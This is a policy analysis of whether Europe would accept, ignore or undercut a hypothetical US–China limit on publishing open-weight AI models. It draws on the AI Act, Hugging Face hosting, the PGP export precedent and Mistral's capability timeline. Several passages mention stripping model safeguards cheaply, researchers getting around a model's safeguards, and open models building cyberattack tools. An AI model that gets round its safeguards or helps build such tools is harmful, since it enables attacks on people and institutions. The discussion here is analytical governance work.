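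Open-weight models now provide much of that competition. A European company that finds Claude too expensive can run GLM-5.3 or Large 4 instead, or threaten to switch when negotiating the price. A release limit that covered Chinese developers would gradually make these alternatives weaker and give the owners of closed American models more power over prices. Von der Leyen's strategy of buying the best AI from others therefore gives Europe its own reason to be wary of a limit on open weights, even if no European company reaches the frontier.

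## Could models restricted elsewhere be released from Europe?

If a US–China release limit kept a model's weights off American and Chinese websites, the weights could still be released from Europe. Anyone who obtains them can post them on a European server within hours, and improving an older open-weight model costs little. Training a new model above the limit would cost more than $100 million, and Mistral is the only European company likely to try soon. A developer that moved to Paris from California or Hangzhou would still have to deal with the US or Chinese government. No such limit exists yet, so these judgements are based on current law and similar cases.

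The table compares the four routes, assuming a hypothetical ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Route | What it needs | Which law applies | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A European firm trains and publishes a model | About $130 million of computing, an experienced team | AI Act, national export law | Its own government, the European Commission, Washington through chip sales |
| An American or Chinese developer publishes from Europe | Chips and a team in Europe | The law of its home country as well as European law | Mainly its home government |
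| Someone in Europe improves an existing open-weight model | The old weights, sometimes only a few chips | Rarely any AI Act duties | Hardly anyone |
| A European host distributes weights made elsewhere | A copy of the weights, storage and bandwidth | Digital Services Act, copyright, trade secrets law | Courts and national authorities, one host at a time |

### Training a new model

Training a model at the ceiling takes about 32 million chip-hours at 3.15 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour. Finishing in four months would take about 11,000 chips like Mistral's, nearly three times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. This route needs only one company, and Mistral may have enough computing capacity by late 2027, even though the EU as a whole is behind. Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) judges that the EU still lacks the chips, infrastructure and home-grown models to compete on equal terms.

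EU law doesn't forbid releasing models from Europe that are restricted elsewhere. The Commission could delay a release if it found a fault in the developer's risk assessment, and France could try to require an export licence. The US could act before a release by restricting chip sales, though it can't take back chips that a company has already installed. Chinese chips would be a poor substitute, because China would be a party to the same limits on AI releases and could refuse to sell them.

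### Moving a developer to Europe

If a Californian company trained a model in the United States and sent the weights to a subsidiary in Paris for publication, the transfer would be an export, which any serious limit would cover. To publish from Paris, the company would have to train the model in Europe and probably keep its American staff out of the work, because US law applies to people as well as files. In *Exploring Cryptographic Software in Debian's Main Archive*, the lawyer Thomsen (2001) warned that people in the United States who posted encryption software to foreign servers remained under US law, even if they acted as individuals.

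In the 1990s, the American company C2Net had an offshore team write its encryption software, as its founder recalls in Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008). C2Net needed only good programmers and ordinary computers, but a frontier laboratory that moved abroad would leave behind most of its researchers and nearly all of its chips.

Washington can also act quickly against its own developers. It issued its June order against Anthropic days after the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic said the government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Geo News' *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, says Anthropic* (2026) describes the measure as export controls. A similar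 order would immediately cut off a Paris subsidiary's European staff from the parent company's models. The same reason would apply to any strong open-weight model, since users can always get around its safeguards.

Beijing's reaction is harder to predict. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech but also called for security and control, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance these goals. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) writes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

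China has also scrutinized an AI company that left. Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export law. A laboratory that moved to Europe to escape a release limit could expect at least as much scrutiny. However, Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* argues that Beijing's main aim in AI is diffusion and global influence, so Beijing might tolerate a European release that spread Chinese technology.

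Neither government can easily stop people from leaving with what they know, if they take no files. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and a release limit would not stop other Europeans from returning to Europe.

### Improving a model that is already public

A limit would leave powerful open-weight models in circulation. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The US House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

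Developers routinely adapt such models. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with about 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026), perhaps because it counts models outside Hugging Face. Most of these derivatives are probably minor variants, such as compressed copies or versions for one task, and very few would interest a government.

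An adaptation could still take a model over the limit. Take a model that a Chinese company trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and published just below the ceiling. A European company that trained it further would need only 10²⁵ FLOP more to reach 10²⁶:

10²⁵ ÷ (3.15 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour) ≈ 3.2 million chip-hours,

or about $13 million at $4 an hour. That is a tenth of the cost of starting from nothing. It is also only a ninth of the original compute, well below the third at which someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider under the AI Act. If the limit depended on tests of hacking ability instead, a few weeks of reinforcement learning on a small cluster might be enough to cross it.

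This route would be most useful soon after a limit took effect, before the base models became outdated, although better training methods would later partly make up for their age.

### How much Europe already uses Chinese models

Many European companies already use Chinese weights and know how to work with them, though there seems to be no reliable figure for how many. Lambert and Brand (2026) studied about 1,500 leading open language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025, then widened their lead over Western competitors. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may download the same model every day, while a bank that runs it for a year may download it only once.

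Ecosia, a German search engine, is replacing Mistral's models with open-weight models including Qwen, GLM and Kimi, according to TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026). The news came three days after Mistral opened its preview of Large 4. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that even EU agencies are evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure.

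Companies that sell independence from foreign technology also distribute Chinese models. LeMagIT's *IA : « Les modèles chinois s’affirment comme des alternatives »* (2026) reports that these models have won over French "sovereign" providers and influenced Mistral's strategy. It also says they account for more than half of all tokens consumed worldwide, but this is hard to check because the largest closed developers publish few comparable figures. Mendès France's *Europe, we have a problem* (2026) reports that Mistral now offers GLM alongside its own models.

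Mendès France put politically sensitive questions about China to models from European providers and collected more than 4,400 answers. The Chinese model GLM, as offered by Mistral, gave propaganda or refused 64 percent of the time in Chinese and 47 percent in English. Running a Chinese model on a European server keeps the data in Europe but doesn't change what the model learned. Mistral's own Medium model denied in 69 of 70 Chinese answers that there are camps in Xinjiang, but never did so in French or English. That doesn't prove Mistral built on a Chinese model, since ordinary Chinese web pages in the training data could have the same effect.

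Regulators would struggle to find everyone who uses a particular set of weights. The House Homeland Security Committee had this difficulty in the United States, where companies adapt and rename models without disclosing their origin. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the administration is considering requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The requirement would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. A European government that wanted to enforce a release limit against users would need a similar disclosure rule.

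### Hugging Face and other hosts

Hugging Face, the main distributor of open-weight models, has French founders and a large office in Paris. But under its *Terms of Service*, users contract with Hugging Face, Inc., a Delaware corporation, so the US government can give it orders directly. Paying organisations can store their files in the EU, but this offers little protection, because an American court gives more weight to who controls the files than to where they are stored.

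French and EU law also apply to Hugging Face's business in Europe. Under the Digital Services Act, the company must act on notices of illegal content and answer orders from national authorities. If the EU had not adopted the release limit, weights above it would normally be legal there, so Hugging Face could receive an American order to delete files that European law allowed it to keep. It would almost certainly obey, since it could otherwise lose its American business.

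The US government would first need a legal basis, because American export law does not generally cover published weights. Hugging Face could also challenge an order in court. In 1996, in a case that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein brought over encryption, a federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution. It remains an open question whether the same applies to model weights, which humans cannot read.

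Hugging Face has political and commercial reasons to resist. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said of the July break-in, "We defended ourselves with an open model" (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*). Stan notes that praise for open models is convenient for a company whose business is hosting them.

Hugging Face has taken content down before, though for other reasons. In 2022 it disabled access to GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an extremist web forum. Books3, a collection of pirated books, became unavailable there in 2023 after copyright complaints. The company appears never to have removed a leading general-purpose model because it was too capable.

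Removing a model's weights would do little once others had copies. In April 2024 Microsoft published the weights of WizardLM-2 and withdrew them almost at once because it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. Users who had already downloaded the model posted it again.

If Hugging Face stopped hosting restricted weights, the largest Chinese alternative, Alibaba's ModelScope, would probably have to do the same under Chinese law. A European cloud company or university could take over. Suppose that 10,000 people downloaded all 2.1 terabytes of a model the size of Large 4. At one euro cent per gigabyte, the traffic would cost

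10,000 × 2,100 GB × €0.01 = €210,000.

A company could afford that, and a file-sharing network such as BitTorrent would spread the cost among the people downloading the model. Mistral published its first model through BitTorrent in 2023.

Users would mainly lose convenience and a trusted source. An anonymous copy could contain altered weights, so the developer or another trusted party would have to publish a checksum, a short code that changes if the file is altered.

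The host's legal position would depend on how it got the weights. If someone had stolen them from Anthropic, Anthropic could sue under the trade secrets law that every EU country has, even without a release limit. But a developer that secretly wanted its model to spread would have no reason to sue, and a European authority would then need a law of its own to order the host to remove the files.

### Why choose the EU, with all its rules?

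The AI Act is the strongest reason to doubt these scenarios, because it applies to any general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. A developer would gain nothing under the Act by moving to Paris, and the move would make its staff, bank accounts and computers easier for the Commission to act against. A company that stays outside the EU can try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds the rights to its image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU, and Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea.

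This argument is convincing for an ordinary release but much weaker for a model that a developer is not allowed to publish at home. The AI Act requires documents, tests and safeguards but allows publication, whereas the release limit would forbid it. A developer determined to publish might accept these requirements, and Mistral, which is already in Paris, has to meet them anyway.

Switzerland and the United Kingdom could still be more attractive. Neither has a general AI law, although both governments have other ways to block a release. Both also have AI researchers to hire. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic employ researchers in Zurich. A Swiss developer could exclude the EU in its licence and publish the weights on a Swiss server, though some people in the EU would still download them. If the developer wanted EU customers, it would have the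 same AI Act duties as an American company, but the Commission would find it harder to collect a fine from a firm with no property in the EU.

Switzerland's drawback is its dependence on American chips. An American rule issued in January 2025 and later withdrawn would have limited how many advanced chips Switzerland could buy, while giving Britain and several EU members nearly free access. The United States could revive that distinction to punish a country that became a haven for restricted models. The Swiss and British governments would also have to consider their relations with the EU if it had joined the limit and they had not.

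### Encryption in the 1990s

Europe has distributed restricted American software before. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and, according to Thomsen, refused most export applications. Phil Zimmermann's email encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet anyway. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996.

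When PGP 5.0 came out in 1997, activists found a legal way to export it. American rules restricted source code in electronic form but not in a printed book. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* describes how Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian privacy activist, and others bought the code in 12 volumes totaling about 6,000 pages. They scanned the pages and used text-recognition software to turn them back into a program.

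Eudes (1997) writes in *The "cypherpunks" liberate PGP* that about 80 volunteers, mostly in Norway and the Netherlands, worked on the scans. They finished at four in the morning on 11 August, in a tent at a hackers' festival in Almere, near Amsterdam. The work took more than 1,000 hours, according to Financial Cryptography. The main archive of the international edition, PGPi, was at the University of Oslo, with mirrors in at least 14 other countries.

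The volunteers' scanning gave companies and universities outside the United States a copy of PGP 5.0 they could use without legal worries. It mattered less for availability than it might seem, because someone had already put a copy on a Dutch server, presumably illegally, as both The Irish Times and IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* mention.

The Debian project, whose volunteers around the world maintain a free operating system, took the simpler approach of keeping encryption programs in a separate "non-US" archive. Debian Wiki's *The non-US archive* places the archive on a server at the Technical University of Dresden in July 1997 and later on one in the Netherlands. Americans could legally download the programs but could not freely send them back out of the country. Debian did nothing to stop its American developers from uploading to the archive, and left them to deal with US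 law themselves.

The United States relaxed the rules for open-source encryption in January 2000. Towns (2002) writes in *Cryptographic software in main archive* that officials did so because they had decided such software was already available abroad. Debian moved its encryption programs into the main archive in March 2002 and dropped the non-US archive with its June 2005 release. There were probably other causes for the rule change too. Thomsen credits years of lobbying by industry and public interest groups, and Bernstein's lawsuit added to the pressure.

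In December 1998, European governments partly met American wishes by agreeing, with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, to restrict mass-market encryption above a certain strength. But the agreement kept an exemption for software in the public domain, which protected PGPi and Debian. A similar exemption in today's EU rules would help anyone who redistributed weights that were already public.

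The comparison between weights and encryption is strongest for distribution. Both are files, and one legal copy in Oslo or Dresden was enough to supply the world. In both cases, American law could reach Americans who helped but not the foreigners who ran the servers. Printing, which worked for exporting encryption code, would not work for weights, because those of Large 4 would fill about 840 million pages at 2,500 bytes a page.

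The comparison with encryption fails when it comes to producing a model. Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP largely alone, and in 1997 the German programmer Werner Koch began releasing GnuPG, a free program that does the same job, which he wrote from a published standard. Europeans could therefore write their own encryption software as well as copy American programs, using ordinary computers and spare time. A model at the hypothetical ceiling costs $130 million in computing alone and needs chips whose sale the US government controls. If developers in the United States and China kept their weights secure, volunteers in Europe would have nothing new to copy.

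Very capable models also pose a different danger from encryption, because they can help carry out an attack. Governments feared that encryption would hide criminals' messages, but it also protected banks and shops, and most users only wanted privacy. European officials who tolerated PGP on a university server might act quickly against weights that had helped someone shut down a hospital.

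## Would Europe accept, ignore or undercut a US–China limit?

European governments would probably ignore a US–China release limit at first, because no European model would come near it. If the US and China set the limit at the November 2026 frontier, Mistral would reach it around early 2028. Most European governments would then adopt some version of the limit, late and under their own law, especially if the US pressed them. France is the most likely to refuse, and Mistral has the most to gain from exceeding the limit. Because no such limit exists, these are inferences from incentives, law and precedent.

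The three responses differ in what Europeans do, whatever their governments say. A European country accepts the limit if it stops its developers from publishing models that exceed it. It ignores the limit if it neither restricts its developers nor helps them exceed it. Europe undercuts the limit if someone there publishes or hosts weights that the limit forbids and gains customers, money or influence by doing so.

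A government and a company in the same country can respond differently. If Mistral published a model above the limit and the French government did nothing, the government would be ignoring the limit while Mistral undercut it. The United States and China could therefore tolerate European governments ignoring the limit only as long as no European developer could exceed it.

### When would a ceiling first affect Mistral?

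Suppose that the two powers set the ceiling at 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the record of November 2026, which belongs to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If Mistral's best model scores s and Mistral improves by 14 points a year, the frontier's pace since September 2024, the time left is

(174 − s) / 14 years.

Large 4 has no official score, but its results on other tests suggest 154 to 157. The midpoint, 155.5, is 18.5 points below the ceiling, a gap Mistral would close in about 1.3 years at 14 points a year. Counting from the release of the weights at the end of October 2026, it would reach the ceiling in late February 2028. Medium 3.5, the last Mistral model with a measured score, had 142.5 points in April 2026. Starting from that model gives 2.25 years, or July 2028.

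February 2028 is 15 months after Fable 5.2, longer than Mistral's lag of about ten months behind the frontier, because Fable 5.2 was unusually strong. Epoch AI's trend line puts the frontier at 168 points in mid-November 2026 and does not reach 174 until April 2027.

When Epoch AI launched the index, each five-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. If that still holds, a model at the ceiling could handle tasks about 13 times as long as Large 4 can.

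Other ceilings and speeds give these dates, all starting from 155.5 points at the end of October 2026:

| Ceiling | Mistral gains 10 points a year | 14 points a year | 20 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | July 2027 | April 2027 | March 2027 |
| 174 (the record of November 2026) | September 2028 | February 2028 | October 2027 |
| 188 (a further year of frontier progress) | January 2030 | February 2029 | June 2028 |

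Mistral's models improved by an average of ten points a year from its first Large model in February 2024 to Medium 3.5. The figure of 20 points a year is a guess at what its planned sixfold increase in computing might allow. Mistral says Large 4 shows "no signs of saturation" and promises rapid improvement, which Maier rightly calls a forecast rather than a result. Still, Mistral gained about 13 points in the six months between Medium 3.5 and Large 4, so 20 a year is not absurd.

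Setting the limit at the lowest ceiling in the table, Claude Fable 5's level, would not be useful, because open-weight models have probably reached that level already. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Claude Fable 5 was more than 93 days old by then.

A ceiling of 174 would restrict Chinese developers well before it restricted Mistral. At the lag Raschka measured, Moonshot would match Fable 5.2 in February 2027. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed by four months on average, which would put the date in March. The formula gives a later date for Moonshot, September 2027, starting from Kimi K3's 157.3 points in July. Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind on Raschka's count, would reach the ceiling in about May. European governments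 would therefore have at least five months, and perhaps a year, to see whether China and the United States kept their agreement before a European model reached the ceiling.

### What the sum leaves out

The index would make a poor legal limit. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so a model's score can shift when new results come in, even if the model hasn't changed. A model that was legal at release could later exceed the limit. Negotiators would have to freeze one version of the index, and would need test results before a release, since a model has no score until it has results on four benchmarks.

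It also measures general ability, while governments worry most about particular skills. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low score while being very capable in its field. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, trails the closed frontier by six to seven months in hacking and cyber defence. If Large 4 is nearly as good as GLM-5.3 at these skills, a ceiling at the November 2026 level of cyber skill could affect Mistral in the second half of 2027.

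The formula assumes smooth progress, whereas Mistral's scores jump with each flagship. It also ignores the limit's own effect on Mistral's pace. Mistral could no longer learn from new Chinese weights above the ceiling, which would slow it down, but it might gain customers who want open models, and their business would pay for more chips. Reaching the ceiling also matters only if Mistral wants to publish the model, and it has kept its best model closed before.

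These errors could easily move the date by half a year in either direction, which matters because Europe is slow to pass laws. The Dutch have twice followed American chip rules with similar rules of their own, each time about eleven months later. If a release limit took effect in January 2027 and Europe followed at that speed, European rules would begin in December 2027, barely two months before the central estimate for Mistral.

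### Three responses to three kinds of deal

The table crosses the responses with the hypothetical deals described earlier: parallel pledges, a binding ceiling, and a ceiling with pressure on third countries.

| | Parallel pledges | Binding ceiling | Ceiling with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Unlikely, since nobody asks and the thresholds may be secret | Unlikely before a European model comes close, plausible afterwards | Most likely in the end, with delays and exceptions |
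| Ignore | Most likely, at no cost | Most likely until about 2028 | Possible for a while, mainly as slow negotiation |
| Undercut | Legally easy, with uncertain gains | Most tempting for Mistral | Costly for a company, easy for an anonymous host |

If the US and China made parallel pledges, a European government might announce a matching one, because that would be easy and look responsible. Restricting a developer would be harder, because the thresholds might rest on classified tests, so Europeans might not know what to forbid. Europe could ignore the pledges without penalty. Undercutting them would also be legal, but Mistral couldn't count on the profits, because either the US or China could loosen its threshold and let its own developers back into the market.

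Under a **binding ceiling**, Europe would share the safety benefit without giving anything up. As long as Mistral was below the ceiling, a European rule would restrain nobody, so few ministers would push for it. Ministers would also doubt that the deal would last. In September, Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026) noted in *CEIAS Considers* that Trump and Xi had extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027. If a release limit also needed renewing every few months, it would be a weak reason to change the AI Act.

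Europe's incentives would change once Mistral could build a model above the ceiling. Chinese developers would have reached the ceiling earlier, so many free models would already be available just below it. Mistral could stand out by publishing a stronger one, which no American or Chinese competitor could legally match. But the danger would also be greatest then, because Mistral's model would be the only public one with that capability, and criminals could use it against European hospitals as easily as American ones. A European government that had ignored the ceiling for a year would for the first time have a safety reason of its own to accept it.

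If the United States and China directly pressed Europe to follow their limit, European governments would find it harder to ignore, though they could spend many months asking for clarifications. Few would openly back a developer against both powers. Mistral would risk its chip supply by releasing a model that exceeded the limit, and companies that do business in the United States might avoid the model. Anonymous uploaders wouldn't face these risks, so some undercutting would probably continue whatever governments decided.

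If China applied this pressure, it would contradict its own Global AI Governance Initiative, which French diplomats would surely quote in response. The initiative, from October 2023, asks AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and laws, and calls for equality among countries in developing AI, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

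### How would Europeans divide?

The United Kingdom would probably be the first to accept a limit. It tends to follow Washington in joining or rejecting AI agreements. In February 2025 the EU and more than 60 countries, including China, endorsed the Paris AI summit statement. The United States and Britain refused because of its references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In November 2026 Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration, though no EU country did. A limit would also affect Britain little, since no British company publishes large general models.

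Research ties show a similar pattern. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that the United Kingdom and Germany are moving closer to the United States and away from China in AI research, while France, Italy and the Netherlands are becoming more integrated with both. This is weak evidence of how governments would act, because scientists choose their own partners, but it suggests that a break with China would hurt French and Dutch researchers more than British or German ones.

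The Dutch government might support a limit on model weights in exchange for lighter rules on chipmaking machines. ASML's stake in Mistral is worth about €2 billion, if it is still around 9.5 percent, while the MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. A Dutch minister who could make this trade would have good reason to try. There is no sign that anyone has proposed it, and Mistral would strongly object.

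The European Commission would want a common European answer and would welcome an agreement based on testing and thresholds. It has no general power to forbid publication, so it would probably start by asking developers whose models are near the limit for more evidence under the AI Act. This would be a form of acceptance, decided separately for each model.

France has the strongest reasons to refuse a US–China limit, because it owns part of Mistral through its state investment bank and wants an alternative to American and Chinese AI. But it could use its export controls to stop Mistral's releases within weeks, much faster than any EU law could. France's choice would therefore largely decide what Europe does in the first year after Mistral reached the limit.

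Switzerland could agree to almost any limit without affecting anyone. Training Apertus has taken about a thirteenth of 10²⁶ FLOP so far. The Swiss government would probably wait for the EU, as it did in February 2022, when it adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia after hesitating for a few days. It would face a harder decision if a foreign developer or host moved to Switzerland to avoid the rules.

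Mistral's response is hard to predict from its commercial interests. Nolan reports that it pitches Large 4 to companies worried about losing access to closed AI. Those customers would want its strongest model, but they need the weights on their own servers, which Mistral can provide without publishing them. It could deliver a model above the ceiling to a bank or ministry under contract and publish only weaker ones. Black Forest Labs already sells the weights of its newest image model this way.

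Such private sales would technically comply with a limit on publication and preserve most of the developers' income. But they would weaken the limit in practice, because each additional customer with a copy could leak the weights. American and Chinese negotiators would probably want to restrict these sales too, which would make the limit much harder for Europeans to accept.

### Does Europe have only rules and no leverage?

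The economist Alicia García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, doubts that Europe's answer matters much. She places Europe in the "N-2", everyone except the United States and China. Europe has a large economy but is far behind in computing and frontier models, and it is left out of the talks even when they concern the pace of AI development. In her view, von der Leyen's support for slowing down and the call by eight EU leaders had no effect on the September summit.

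García Herrero notes that the AI Act already contains the tools that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asks for, such as model evaluation, incident reporting and capability thresholds, yet neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to use them. She expects the two powers to manage incidents between themselves, with one club for America's allies and another, led by China, for the Global South. Brussels would be left regulating products it does not make. She concludes that "rules without leverage are not governance" and likens them to a customs regime for other people's technology, which would hardly stop digital goods.

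She is right about the seat. None of the three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 included Europeans, and nothing in the published outcomes reflects European proposals. *The AI summit that got derailed* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reaches a similar verdict. It describes how Ukraine displaced AI at the EU leaders' meeting in Dublin on 13 November and says that leverage comes from hard power, never from declarations. It also complains that the meeting produced no concluding document, though that is normal for an informal summit. But the interruption does illustrate a weakness, because European governments depend on American help with the war in Ukraine and would think carefully before quarrelling with Washington over model weights.

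The part about products Europe does not make is less accurate. Mistral opened its preview of Large 4 eleven days after her article appeared, and Downing reported that independent tests ranked it the best model from outside the United States and China. That distinction is modest, but a release limit would make it more valuable. If customs cannot stop digital goods, Washington and Beijing could not keep a European model out either. Europe's leverage over a release limit would come from its ability to undercut the limit, and would have little to do with the AI Act.

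This leverage hardly exists yet. By the calculation above, no European developer could exceed a ceiling of 174 before late 2027 unless it built on someone else's weights. A negotiator in Washington could reasonably leave Europe out now and deal with it later, but that plan would be much riskier by 2028.

García Herrero also explains why China is unlikely to accept a ceiling. China is narrowing the gap with the United States in models and adding electricity supply much faster, so a slowdown would hold it back just as its advantages began to count. On 29 July 2026 it founded its World AI Cooperation Organization, which is centred on open-source models. If China nevertheless agreed to restrict open weights, a serious event would probably have changed its mind, and that event would presumably have alarmed Europeans too. Predictions based on European attitudes in 2026 may therefore underestimate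 Europe's willingness to accept a limit.

### What research on AI agreements implies

Political scientists often call countries such as France or the Netherlands middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that scholars disagree on the definition, looking at material and military capability, regional influence, behaviour in international institutions and how a country describes itself. It also finds that research on these countries deals mostly with AI governance in general, and seldom with the rules they have adopted for general-purpose models. For a release limit, it matters most whether a developer in the country could soon exceed it, which is true of France but not of Switzerland.

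*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed proposal, assumes that such countries will be needed. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The agreement is meant to assure both countries that "neither they nor anyone else" is advancing towards superintelligence. States with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development" may join the council later, but it is meant to stay small so that it can act quickly.

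That proposal covers AI development, which is much broader than a release limit, but its admission rule rewards leverage, which can encourage countries to acquire it. The Netherlands would have a good claim to a seat because of ASML. France's claim would grow as Mistral improved, so a government that wanted a seat would have a reason to help its developer approach the ceiling.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a signatory's incentives may depend heavily on the gap between the leading country and the next, and assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. The same reasoning applies to China and Europe. If Mistral is ten months behind the frontier and Kimi K3.1 Pro is three months behind, then China's best open-weight model is also about seven months ahead of Europe's. A Chinese government that accepted a ceiling because America worried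 about a rival seven months behind would have the same worry about Mistral. If a binding ceiling began without any request to Europe, a request would probably follow soon.

The paper also assumes that states willing to negotiate a limit would share a belief that AI is very dangerous, and it cites a 2023 statement on that danger signed by leading figures in the US and China. This assumption is reasonable for the negotiators but weaker for a country asked to join later, because that country never chose the agreement. Europeans may believe in the danger and still suspect that the limit was designed to protect American prices or Chinese market share.

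### Would the EU welcome a limit that resembled its own law?

Those who think Europe would accept a limit can point to the AI Act, which already uses thresholds, tests and incident reports. If the US and China adopted similar tools, European companies would no longer be the only ones bearing the cost, and the Commission could present the agreement as a success for European ideas. It would also be awkward for the EU to object after the September speeches and the leaders' call at the United Nations.

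Europe's record suggests it would accept a US–China limit only in form, because the AI Act regulates open releases without forbidding them, and France and Germany have pushed to loosen even its compute threshold. The EU has been most willing to endorse broad texts that have no direct effect on companies, such as the 2025 Paris statement.

An agreement between two rivals might also resemble the AI Act less than its European supporters hoped. Under the Act, developers can see the criteria, answer the Commission's findings and go to court. American and Chinese national security agencies would probably keep their tests of models' hacking or biological weapons skills secret. The Commission would find it hard to forbid a release on the basis of results it couldn't show to the developer or a judge.

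The EU might welcome the announcement but apply the limit through its own procedure. It would closely scrutinize any model above the ceiling and require the developer to show that publishing it was safe. That might stop most dangerous releases, but the EU would still make the decision, and Washington or Beijing might not regard that as accepting the limit.

### Would exclusion lead to defiance?

Europeans might instead resist a limit because they had no part in making it. The angry reactions to Pax Silica and the MATCH Act seem to support this prediction.

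Europeans' actual responses to American pressure have been milder. The EU joined Pax Silica after all, and the Dutch government eventually extended its export controls to the chipmaking machines it had first left out. These cases suggest that excluding Europeans leads to delay and demands for changes more often than to open defiance. But neither case required a European country to give up something it considered vital to its independence.

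In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Britain had helped negotiate the agreement and had received American weapon designs since 1958, so it had less need for atmospheric tests. France was still developing its arsenal. President Kennedy offered nuclear help if France signed, but Charles de Gaulle refused, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

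France treated the spread of nuclear weapons differently from their development. It stayed out of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was largely the work of the United States and the Soviet Union, but declared that it would behave as if it had signed. It joined in 1992. In AI, training a model is roughly like building a weapon, and publishing its weights is roughly like spreading one. If France followed this precedent, it would reject any limit on what Mistral may train but might accept a limit on what Mistral publishes, perhaps without ever signing the agreement.

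The comparison is weak because France had little to gain from giving away nuclear weapons, whereas Mistral has built its reputation on giving away models. The French government would also be restraining a private company with foreign shareholders rather than its own military. Still, the distinction gives French officials a way to cooperate without appearing to obey, and it would let Mistral keep improving its models.

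### What would change Europe's answer?

A seat in the talks would help win Europe's acceptance, mainly because Europeans could then shape the exceptions. On Pax Silica, written assurances from the Commission were enough to win over the doubtful governments. The talks could also include more countries. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 had 28 participants, including the United States, China, Britain and the EU, although it created no obligations. Choosing who would represent Europe would be difficult, because the Commission could speak for the market but not for national security, and other European governments would resent a French seat.

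Europeans learned in June that Washington could cut off their access to American models within days, and a limit on open weights would remove the obvious alternative. Guaranteed access to the restricted models would answer this deeper objection, but a promise from one American president might not bind the next. A guarantee would be more convincing if copies of the strongest closed models ran in European data centres that the US government could not switch off. Anthropic or OpenAI would then have to trust Europeans to guard the weights.

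Access would also have to be affordable. García Herrero gives the price of a million input tokens as $0.14 for DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company that used a billion input tokens a day would pay about $51,000 a year for V4 Flash and $1.8 million for GPT-5.5. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-5.5 is the stronger model. Existing Chinese weights would also remain available, but as they aged, a guarantee of access that didn't cover price would be worth less each year.

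A serious incident could change opinions faster than any negotiation. The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect less than a year after the Grok scandal. But the response would depend heavily on the kind of model involved. The summer's break-ins involved closed models under test, and European leaders responded by asking for testing and oversight. If investigators traced an attack on a European hospital to published weights, the demand would be to stop the next release. France could then act within weeks, and Mistral would find it very hard to argue that its next model should be an exception.

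American pressure through chips and cloud services would probably get European governments to comply fastest, but it would also make them more eager for models that Washington cannot control.
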